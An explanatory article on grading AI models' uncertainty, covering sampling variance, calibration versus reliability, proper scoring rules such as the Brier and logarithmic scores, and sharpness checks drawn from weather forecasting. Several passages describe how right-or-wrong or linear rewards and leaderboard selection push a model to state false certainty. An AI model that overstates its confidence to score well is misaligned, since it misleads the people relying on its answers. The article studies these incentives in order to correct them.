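# How to reward honest uncertainty in AI models without treating it as unreliability

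## What it means for a model's answers to vary

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often has to answer questions that neither its training nor the conversation settles. Suppose two models are asked a question with two possible answers, A and B, and the evidence favours A but isn't conclusive. One model answers "70% A" and the other answers "A, certainly". A grader that marks answers only as right or wrong gives both models full marks if A is true and no marks if B is true.

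Suppose two models answer 100 such questions, and A is true in 70 of them. The first model answers "70% A" each time, and the second says A is certain. Both score 70, but people who rely on the first model know in advance that about three answers in ten will be wrong, while people who rely on the second get 30 wrong answers stated as certain. Some graders even mark "70% A" down for sounding unsure, which pushes a model in training towards the second style. Whether these graders have a point depends on what is varying, and AI testers use the word "variance" for several different things.

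### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, if option *k* has the score $z_k$, its probability among the options is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With two options, a gap of 0.85 between their scores gives the higher-scoring option a 70% chance and the other 30%. A gap of 14 gives the lower-scoring option less than one chance in a million.

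Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, and it is the main reason the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities. High temperatures flatten the probabilities, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token. For longer answers, people estimate the probabilities of whole answers by sampling many complete responses and counting how often each answer comes up, rather than computing them directly.

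Answers can differ even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mostly to server load. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, a computer can evaluate (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ as 0 but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 as 0.1. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, the resulting difference can change which one the model picks.

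The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then adjust it in further stages called post-training. In one of these stages, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scorer gives each a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In mathematics, the scorer can be a program that checks the result. For requests without a checkable result, developers often use a reward model, a second model trained to score answers, usually on examples of which answers people preferred. The algorithm uses only the reward, so if "A, certainly" scores slightly higher than "70% A" for whatever reason, firm wording becomes more common.

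A right-or-wrong reward also affects how much answers differ between runs. Suppose a model has to name A or B with no probability attached, and A is true 70% of the time. The model is right 70% of the time if it names A on every run, but only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) if it names A on 70% of runs and B on the rest. Training on correctness alone therefore favours always naming A, and someone comparing the runs can no longer see that B was a real possibility.

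### Four things that go by the name of variance

A probability stated inside a single answer, such as "70% A", is a probabilistic forecast, which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes instead of picking one. A model that outputs "70% A" a hundred times in a row expresses uncertainty even though its answers don't vary between runs. Stating a probability is the most direct way to express uncertainty, but the number can still be a bad one. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked models for percentages and got mostly multiples of five. On questions with four options, models sometimes gave less than 25% to the answer they had chosen, even though the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%.

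Hedged wording ("probably A") and abstention ("I don't know") convey uncertainty less precisely. Terranova and colleagues had native speakers of seven languages read hedged answers and mark the lowest and highest confidence that each seemed to express. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Abstention is even less precise, because readers learn only that the model's confidence fell below some threshold and don't get its best guess. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, therefore recommend hedging as an alternative to answering flatly or declining to answer. They add that if a model hedges everything equally, readers can't use the hedges to judge any particular answer.

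Different answers across runs are harder to interpret. They can express uncertainty, and Yona and colleagues define a model's intrinsic uncertainty by how likely it is to produce conflicting answers. They propose that "I am uncertain" should mean that another run might well give a different answer. But variation can also be plain error, as when a model gets a simple sum right four times and wrong the fifth. Nor do consistent answers prove that a model is certain or correct.

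Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose between A and B at random with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls. Asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. In OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every training stage, the mismatch grew with post-training. The average distance from the requested distributions (0 is a perfect match, 1 the worst possible) was 0.24 after the initial training on text, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. These results show that a model can give the same answer on every run even when it can report a spread. They do not refute the definition that Yona and colleagues use, because imitating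 a given distribution is a different task from being unsure of a fact.

Agreement across runs also does not establish that an answer is right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3, running each question eight times with written reasoning and eight times without. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so majority voting did not become less useful overall. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. It found that consistent behaviour usually went with correct answers, but on hard tasks the graders marked 52 of 61 consistent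 cases wrong. About 30% of those 52 were grading errors in which the answer was correct but worded differently.

Of the ways a model's answers can vary, giving different answers to reworded questions is the most likely to be an error. For example, "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" are the same request (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). If a model gives an answer a 90% probability under one wording and 30% under another, at least one figure must be wrong, because the evidence has not changed. Such a swing may indicate that the model has little basis for its answer, but a reader who sees only one response can't detect it. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and found that much of the reported sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring, which often rejected correct answers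 phrased in unexpected ways. When a language model judged the answers by their meaning, the variation shrank substantially.

These signals don't all measure the same thing. Terranova and colleagues compared four of them in 23 versions of open models: the probabilities of the answer tokens, agreement across ten runs, hedged wording and stated percentages. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities matched the actual rate of correct answers best, followed by agreement, hedged wording and stated percentages. On open questions, tested with fewer models, hedged wording did somewhat better than token probabilities. The models were small to medium-sized, and the ranking may not hold for the largest ones, because Rabanser and colleagues report that those models' stated confidence has recently improved noticeably.

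### Two meanings of "reliability"

In meteorology, a reliable forecast is one whose probabilities match what happens. Rain forecast with probability *p* should occur with frequency *p*, according to *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, part of the user guide of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Statisticians call this property calibration, and *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) uses the two words as synonyms. Calibration is a property of many forecasts and their outcomes taken together, so one rainy day cannot show whether "70%" was a good forecast.

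AI testers usually use "reliability" in the sense given in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which is "whether a model consistently produces correct outputs" across repeated runs and close variants of a task. In one task, the model has to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is visible in the picture, so a model that gets it right on one run and wrong on another has a defect.

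Under the two meanings, the model that answered "70% A" can be both reliable and unreliable. If its 70% answers come true 70% of the time, a meteorologist would call it perfectly reliable, but an AI tester would call it unreliable because its favoured answer is wrong 30% of the time. No model can be right every time on questions that its evidence leaves open. But it can leave out the "70%" and sound as if it is always right, and a grader who uses the tester's meaning may reward it for that. Using "calibration" for the match between probabilities and outcomes, and "reliability" for being right every time, removes the ambiguity.

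Rabanser and colleagues include both consistency and calibration in their account of agent reliability, but measure them separately. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, where "variance is a liability", they split reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. Their measure of consistency is $(2p-1)^2$, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. It is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails. Calibration falls under predictability, and they measure it by asking the agent after each task how confident it is and comparing the reply with the result. Their scheme therefore penalises erratic behaviour without penalising an honest "70%". That distinction is lost if someone shortens the scheme to "less variance is better" and applies that to the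 content of an answer.

"Consistency" can also mean more than one thing. The meteorologist Allan Murphy used it for agreement between a forecast and the forecaster's own best judgement. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by an international working group, repeats his definitions. In Murphy's sense, a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely but announces 100% is inconsistent, however often they repeat the announcement.

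### Missing knowledge and chance

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge would remove it, and aleatoric if it comes from chance in the world. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the example of two coins. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but nobody has looked at it. The right forecast for heads is 50% for both coins. Looking at the second coin would change its forecast to 0% or 100%, while no amount of study would improve the forecast for the first.

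A grader can reasonably want uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge to shrink, provided the model has actually learned something, but a model that becomes more certain how a fair coin will land has become worse. The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different responses. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent should look up a missing fact or defer to someone else, but should ask a clarifying question when the request is ambiguous.

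That last case shows that the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less clear than the coin examples suggest. Ambiguity in a question is usually defined as irreducible, yet a chatbot can often remove it by asking the user. For reasons like this, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the distinction breaks down in conversation. They also find that experts disagree even about simple cases. For the unseen coin, some definitions put epistemic uncertainty at its maximum because the two remaining possibilities contradict each other completely, while others put it near zero because only two possibilities remain. For grading, it is usually enough to ask what information the model had, or could have got, when it answered.

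### Why weather forecasting is the model to learn from

Weather services issue forecasts every day and learn the outcomes within hours or days. Meteorologists have spent decades comparing the two, which they call verification. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) credits meteorologists with developing much of the methodology of verification.

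An invented year of rain forecasts in the JWGFVR guide illustrates what such a record offers. The forecast was "rain" on 120 days, and it rained on 82 of them, or 68%. It was "no rain" on 245 days, and it rained on 23 of those, or 9%. If the forecaster had announced "68%" and "9%" instead, the forecasts would have been calibrated over that year and more informative than a bare yes or no. But it rained on 29% of all days, so a forecaster who announced "29%" every morning would also have been calibrated, yet would not have helped anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Those forecasts lack sharpness, which Gneiting and colleagues define as how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. They want forecasts to be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated.

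Weather forecasters treat disagreement between model runs as information, then check whether the runs disagreed by the right amount. They use an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 18 of 20 members produce rain, the forecast is a 90% chance of rain. In one three-month check by ECMWF of forecasts for the sixth day ahead, more than a millimetre of rain fell on only 60% of the occasions to which the forecast had given 90%. Those forecasts were overconfident, and ECMWF advises adjusting the probabilities accordingly.

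Language models are harder to check than weather forecasters, because many of the questions they answer have no outcome that becomes known quickly or publicly, and the grader may be another fallible model. Scores also affect models more strongly, because training uses them to change a model's behaviour directly. Meteorologists faced a milder form of this problem, since human forecasters might shade a forecast to improve their scores. They addressed it with proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe.

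## Choosing a score that makes honesty pay

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. Evaluators average that number over many forecasts to compare forecasters, and developers can use it as a reward in training. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*. The rule is proper if no report has a better expected score, calculated using *p*, than *q* = *p*. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The definition also works when *p* is how often the event happens on questions of a given kind, so it can be applied to language models without settling whether they have beliefs.

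### Why the Brier score is proper

The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it didn't". Lower is better. The loss is $(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $q^2$ if it doesn't, so the expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p - 2pq + q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ doesn't depend on the report. The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

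In the previous section's question, A is true with probability 0.7. A model that reports 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and reporting 1.0 raises it to 0.30. No model with the same evidence can get its expected loss below 0.21, because the evidence leaves the question open. The extra 0.09 for reporting 1.0 comes from exaggerating its confidence.

### A reasonable-looking score that trains exaggeration

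Squaring the difference may look like a technicality. The plain distance between report and outcome is easier to explain, and it also gives 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for the worst possible one. But its expected value is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + (1-2p)q,$$

which for *p* = 0.7 is 0.7 − 0.4*q*. This falls steadily as the report rises. An honest 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42, while a false claim of certainty has only 0.30. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that under this score it always pays to move the report to 0 or 1, unless the forecaster's belief is exactly 50%.

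A developer who used one minus this distance as a reward would give "70% A" an average of 0.58 and "100% A" an average of 0.70, unintentionally teaching the model to claim certainty. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) lists this reward, called the linear score, among improper rules still in common use.

Statisticians have made similar mistakes with more elaborate formulas. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss a criterion for choosing between models that adds the forecast's variance to its squared error. A forecaster scored this way does best by reporting a single value and hiding all uncertainty.

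Right-or-wrong marking counts the option given the highest probability as the answer, so "70% A" and "A, certainly" get the same marks. Gneiting and Raftery classify this rule as proper but not strictly proper. A model that exaggerates its confidence in its top answer can expect the same score as one that reports its confidence honestly.

### How meteorologists arrived at proper scores

Weather forecasters had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed his score. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) described forecasters who either ignored the official scoring system or ended up "playing the system" by forecasting whatever would score well instead of what they expected. Brier wanted a scheme that "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way".

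Brier illustrated his score with ten actual forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are double those of the formula above. By that formula, the forecasts had an average loss of about 0.10. A forecaster with no skill who said "30%" every time would have had a loss of 0.21, and one who said "0%" every time would have had 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Some of his colleagues criticised the score at first. He attributed this to misunderstanding and to their disillusionment at how seldom they could forecast rain with much confidence.

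The logarithmic score came from statistics at about the same time. In *Rational Decisions*, a 1952 paper based on a 1951 lecture, Good (1992, reprint) suggested encouraging accurate probability estimates by rewarding forecasters with the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Good also noted the method's connection with information theory.

Wilks recounts in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that the Weather Bureau began officially issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, which made the question practical for many more forecasters. Two years later Allan Murphy and Ed Epstein published a note on "hedging", meaning reporting a probability that differs from one's true belief. A forecaster who believes 70% but announces 100% is hedging in this sense, which is nearly the opposite of using hedged wording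 such as "probably A". "Shading the report" is a less confusing name for it.

In *Playing the score*, Jolliffe sets two statements from the 1967 note side by side. The first is that meteorologists should not shade their probabilities. The second, which goes back to a panel discussion reported in 1952, is that a meteorologist judged by a particular scoring system "can, and should, be expected to 'hedge'" to get the best possible score. Both are reasonable, and they conflict only if the score rewards shading. A strictly proper score removes the conflict because the honest report has the best expected score. According to Gneiting and Raftery, the word "proper" apparently dates from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Murphy.

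### Does a proper score reward vagueness?

One worry about rewarding uncertainty is that models will learn to say "maybe" to everything. Under a proper score this doesn't pay.

Suppose A is true on 70% of questions overall, but there are two equally common kinds of question, and A is true on 90% of one kind and 50% of the other. If a model can't tell the two kinds apart, it does best by always saying "70%", which gives an average Brier loss of 0.21. A model that can tell them apart and says "90%" or "50%" accordingly has an average loss of 0.09 on the first kind and 0.25 on the second, or 0.17 overall. If that model says "70%" every time to be safe, its average loss rises to 0.21.

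Bluffing doesn't work either. A model that can't distinguish the kinds and reports "90%" and "50%" at random has an expected loss of 0.25. Its reports are as varied as the better-informed model's, but they are unrelated to the outcomes. The usual way to split the Brier score separates calibration from resolution, which shows where such differences in loss come from.

A model that says "50%" to everything also has a loss of 0.25, so some forecasts score better than others even when none of them use knowledge of the particular question. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score that averages over individual forecasts can give every constant forecast the same expected result. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to a simple baseline, such as always stating the overall frequency.

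Evaluators often express that comparison as a skill score, the percentage improvement over the baseline. This can make a proper score improper. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that the Brier skill score stays proper if the baseline comes from other data, but not if it comes from the outcomes being forecast. The distortion shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, so it matters mainly for small test sets.

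### The convex curve behind every proper score

In 1971 the statistician L. J. Savage described all proper scores at once. Each one corresponds to a convex function, meaning a curve that never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. The result is easiest to state for rewards, so take the Brier loss with a minus sign. Let $G(p)$ be the expected reward of an honest forecaster who believes *p*, and let $G'$ be the slope of that curve. The reward for reporting *q* is then

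$$S(q,1) = G(q) + (1-q)\,G'(q), \qquad S(q,0) = G(q) - q\,G'(q),$$

where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. For the Brier score $G(q) = -q(1-q)$, half the function that Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in an earlier version of their paper, give for Brier's two-term form. The slope is $2q-1$, and putting both into the formulas gives $-(1-q)^2$ and $-q^2$, as it should.

The curve also shows why a forecaster can't gain by misreporting. A forecaster who believes *p* and reports *q* has an expected reward of $G(q) + (p-q)\,G'(q)$, which is the height at *p* of the tangent to the curve at *q*. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the expected reward is at most $G(p)$, which the forecaster gets by reporting *q* = *p*. In the running example with the Brier curve, a forecaster who believes 0.7 has an expected reward of −0.25 if they report 0.9 and −0.21 if they report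 0.7.

Conversely, every strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper score. Gneiting and Raftery credit this result to both McCarthy and Savage, and they supply a rigorous version because Savage called his own "figurative". For right-or-wrong marking, the curve is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which consists of two straight pieces. A line that touches one of them at 0.7 also touches it at 1.0, so reports of 0.7 and 1.0 receive the same score.

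### Brier, logarithmic or spherical?

There are infinitely many strictly convex curves, so we can't choose a score by propriety alone. Besides the Brier score, two strictly proper scores appear most often. The logarithmic loss is $-\ln q$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't. The spherical reward is the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by $\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}$. The table gives expected losses when the event has a 70% chance, with the spherical reward subtracted from 1 so that lower is better in every column.

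| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical | Absolute difference | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The largest practical difference between the Brier and logarithmic scores is how heavily they penalize one confident mistake. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 99 right. One states 99% confidence every time and the other 100%. Their average Brier losses are nearly equal, at 0.0099 and 0.0100. Their average logarithmic losses are 0.056 and infinity, and the second stays infinite however many later answers are correct. Terranova and colleagues found that language models tend to state round percentages, so an evaluator who uses the logarithmic score has to expect some answers of "100%". One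 way to avoid infinite losses is to allow only reports between, say, 0.1% and 99.9%. Within that range, a model still gets its best expected score by reporting its true confidence, and a model that is surer than the limit does best to report the limit.

The logarithmic score's severity is useful when small probabilities matter. If a model reports a risk of 1 in 100 as 1 in 1,000, its expected Brier (quadratic) loss rises by less than 1%, while its expected logarithmic loss rises by 25%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats the choice between the two scores as a value judgment. Choosing the logarithmic score means treating 0.01 and 0.001 as very different probabilities, while choosing the Brier score means treating them as much alike.

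Gneiting and Raftery, crediting Schervish, describe a proper score as a weighting of all the probability thresholds at which people make decisions. For example, if an inspection costs $1 and prevents a loss of $100 when there is a fault, it is worth paying for whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 1%. Other decisions have other thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The logarithmic score weights a threshold *t* by $1/(t(1-t))$, so a 1% threshold counts about 25 times as much as a 50% threshold.

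With more than two options, the logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the correct answer, while the Brier and spherical scores also depend on how the rest is divided among the wrong answers. Suppose one student gives the correct answer 50% and one wrong answer the other 50%, while another gives the correct answer 45% and splits the rest evenly among three wrong ones. The second student does better under both the Brier and the spherical score, despite giving the correct answer a lower probability. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, argues that results like this look arbitrary to the people being marked. He found them in each of five years of a Stanford exam in which students gave probabilities for four possible answers. The objection has less force for language models, because no student has to accept the score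 as fair, and an evaluator may well want to penalise heavy confidence in one particular wrong answer.

The Brier score is a sensible default for testing models that state percentages. It limits the penalty for a wrong answer given at 100%, and it penalizes overstating a probability by 20 points exactly as much as understating it by 20. The logarithmic score suits cases where somebody will act on small risks. The spherical score is also bounded, but it is harder to explain and has little added benefit. Forecasts of quantities such as temperature need a different score, usually the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to a whole range of values.

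### Where the guarantee runs out

A proper score favours honest forecasts only on average, so a worse forecaster can come out ahead by luck on a small test set. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a forecast of 100% will score better than a forecast of 70% seven times in ten. After ten such questions, the exaggerating model still has a 15% chance of being ahead on Brier score. After a hundred, the chance is below one in a thousand.

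The guarantee also requires that the forecaster care only about maximizing the expected score. Risk-averse forecasters have a reason to report probabilities closer to 50%. Bickel cites a calculation by Murphy and Winkler in which a risk-averse forecaster who believes 90% does best to report about 64%. In his own calculations, reports shifted by less than four percentage points when the stakes were small relative to the forecaster's risk tolerance, and the logarithmic score was usually the least affected. Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, which fits the assumption, but a developer can break it by processing the score further, for example by passing a model only if its Brier loss is below 0.05. An answer of "70%" then never passes, because its loss is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while "80%" passes whenever the event happens.

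Contests break the assumption too. Suppose 21 forecasters answer five questions, each with a 70% chance of a yes, and a single prize goes to the best total Brier score. If everyone says "70%", they all tie and each has a 1 in 21 chance of the prize. If one forecaster says "80%" to every question, that forecaster wins outright whenever at least four of the five answers are yes, which happens 53% of the time. Their expected loss per question rises only from 0.21 to 0.22. Saying "60%" would win 47% of the time, so most of the gain comes from giving a different answer from everyone else, but exaggerating wins slightly more often.

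*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* models this more generally and finds that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate probabilities towards zero or one. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) says such misreporting also occurs in real competitions. Yet according to *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024), the most popular way for platforms to choose a winner is by highest total score.

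*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) lists three ways in which a bad incentive can distort forecasts. Forecasters may exploit it deliberately, those who already behave as it rewards may rank highest, or forecasters may learn the rewarded behaviour from their scores. The last two require no intent to exploit the incentive, and they apply directly to AI. A developer who trains many versions of a model and keeps whichever tops a leaderboard is selecting for rank. If the versions are about equally good, the slightly overconfident ones will win more often than their quality justifies. Comparing average scores, with an allowance for chance, avoids most of this problem.

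All proper scores rank a perfect forecaster first, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) stresses that they can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however many forecasts there are. Suppose two models are each right 95% of the time, but one always states 99% confidence and the other always states 90%. The overconfident model has the better Brier loss (0.049 against 0.050), and the underconfident one has the better logarithmic loss (0.215 against 0.240). Someone who chose the score after seeing the results could make either model the winner.

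In practice, proper scores often disagree only slightly. Total scores under the Brier and logarithmic rules put the 1,030 students in Bickel's exam data in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.991. But on one question, a tenth of the students would have fallen in rank by at least 21% of the class if the instructor had switched from the logarithmic to the Brier score. An evaluator should therefore choose the score before the test, based on which errors would do the most harm. If one model's lead disappears under another proper score, the evaluator should treat that as a sign that the models have different faults.

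## Checking calibration first, then sharpness

A proper score shows which of two models forecasts better, but not what is wrong with the worse one. Its probabilities may be too extreme, or they may be calibrated but too similar from question to question to help anyone make a decision. The rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration, from Gneiting and colleagues, addresses the first fault before the second. Under this rule, narrow forecasts count in a model's favour only if they are consistent with the outcomes.

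A grader who penalizes any spread in a model's forecasts skips the calibration check. Suppose three models each estimate the probability that each of the same 100 claims is true, and 60 of them are. Model A assigns 80% to 50 claims, 40 of which are true, and 40% to the other 50, 20 of which are true. Model B assigns 60% to all 100. Model C assigns 100% where A assigns 80%, and 0% where A assigns 40%.

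| Model | Forecasts | Average spread | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% and 40% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| B | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 100% and 0% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The spread of a forecast *f* is *f*(1 − *f*), the variance of a yes-or-no event with that probability. It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. A grader who prefers a small spread ranks C first, even though 30 of C's certain forecasts are wrong. A grader who checks calibration first rejects C, because only 80% of the claims it rated 100% are true, and 40% of the claims it rated 0% are true. A and B are both calibrated, and A wins because it is sharper. The Brier score also ranks A first and C last.

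### Splitting the Brier score into its parts

The calibration error and resolution in the table come from a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973. Put the claims into groups by stated probability. Group *k* has $n_k$ claims out of *N*, a stated probability $f_k$ and a share $o_k$ that turned out to be true. By the same algebra that shows the Brier score to be proper, the average loss within the group is $o_k(1-o_k) + (f_k-o_k)^2$. Averaging over the groups, and writing $\bar o$ for the share of all claims that are true, gives

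$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o\,(1-\bar o)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}.$$

Base uncertainty depends only on the questions. Here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is the Brier score B gets by always stating the overall frequency. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate claims that turn out differently. The claims in A's two groups are true 80% and 40% of the time, each 20 points from the overall 60%, so A's resolution is 0.2² = 0.04 and its Brier score is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20. C has the same resolution because it sorts the claims into the same groups. But its forecasts are off by 20 points in one group and 40 in the other, which adds ½(0.2²) + ½(0.4²) = 0.10 to its Brier score.

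The split is useful because models with the same score can have different faults. Suppose a model D gives "100%" and "20%" where A gives "80%" and "40%". Its calibration error is 0.04 and its resolution is 0.04, so its Brier score is 0.24, the same as B's. Anyone who has D's record can read its "100%" as 80% and its "20%" as 40%, which makes its forecasts as good as A's. A developer could fix D by adjusting its stated confidence in the same way. That wouldn't fix B, which gives every claim the same number, so the developer would have to get B to give higher confidence to claims that are more likely to be true.

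### Four forecasters who all look calibrated

Yes-or-no forecasts are easy to group because many questions get the same percentage. A forecast of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, is a whole distribution, which may never be repeated. The usual check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If a forecast gave a 30% chance of 12 degrees or below and the temperature turns out to be 12, the PIT value is 0.3. When forecasts are correct, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, because a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution. When forecasts are too narrow, too many values land near 0 and 1.

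Gneiting and colleagues used a simulation to show how little an even spread of PIT values proves. On each of 10,000 occasions, nature draws a number μ from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome then comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. In weather terms, μ stands for everything that today's observations reveal about tomorrow. Four imaginary forecasters compete:

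- The ideal forecaster knows μ and gives the correct distribution, with mean μ and variance 1.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always gives the long-run distribution of outcomes, with mean 0 and variance 2.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but gives an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted by one unit, up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, based on an example that Hamill published in 2001, hands each forecast to one of three students at random. One student aims half a unit too high, one aims half a unit too low, and one aims correctly but uses a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

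| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 50% range | Outcomes inside the 90% range | Width of the 90% range | Continuous ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

All four forecasters have almost perfectly even PIT values, and their 50% and 90% ranges contain about the right share of outcomes. The climatological forecaster passes because outcomes follow the long-run distribution across all occasions. The unfocused forecaster errs upwards as often as downwards, and the errors cancel exactly. With Hamill's forecaster, the two biased students produce too many PIT values near 0 and 1, but the third student's overly wide forecasts produce too many in the middle, so the errors cancel almost completely.

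The forecasters differ in the last two columns of the table. The ideal forecaster has the narrowest ranges and the best score, and the climatological forecaster has the widest ranges and the worst score.

Sorting the forecasts into groups before checking them also exposes some of the problems. The wide ranges from Hamill's third student are meant to contain 90% of outcomes but contain about 97%, while the other two students' ranges contain about 86%. The overall figure of 89.5% looked right only because it was averaged over all three students.

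This kind of sorting leads to a stricter standard called autocalibration. A forecaster is autocalibrated if, across all the occasions when they give the same forecast, the outcomes are distributed according to that forecast. For yes-or-no questions, this is the familiar requirement that 80% of the claims rated "80%" are true. Hamill's forecaster and the unfocused forecaster fail it. The climatological forecaster passes, so even this stricter standard can't be used to distinguish someone who ignores the weather map from someone who reads it perfectly.

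### The dispute over sharpness

Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that maximising sharpness among calibrated forecasts is equivalent to finding the ideal forecast. They deliberately stated this "sharpness principle" loosely and did not specify what kind of calibration it needs. They showed that passing a check of probability integral transform (PIT) values is not enough, giving examples of forecasters who pass it but are sharper than the ideal forecaster.

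*Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2012) repeats another such example, which can be illustrated with buses. On odd days a traveller has to wait for both of two buses, each of which takes 10 minutes on average. On even days either bus will do, and each takes 5 minutes on average. All waiting times follow exponential distributions. A forecaster always gives the distribution for a single bus, so the predicted waits are too short on odd days and too long on even days. These errors cancel exactly, so the PIT values are uniform and the forecaster looks calibrated. Yet the forecasts are more confident on average than the true distributions justify, with an average variance of 62.5 instead of 65.6.

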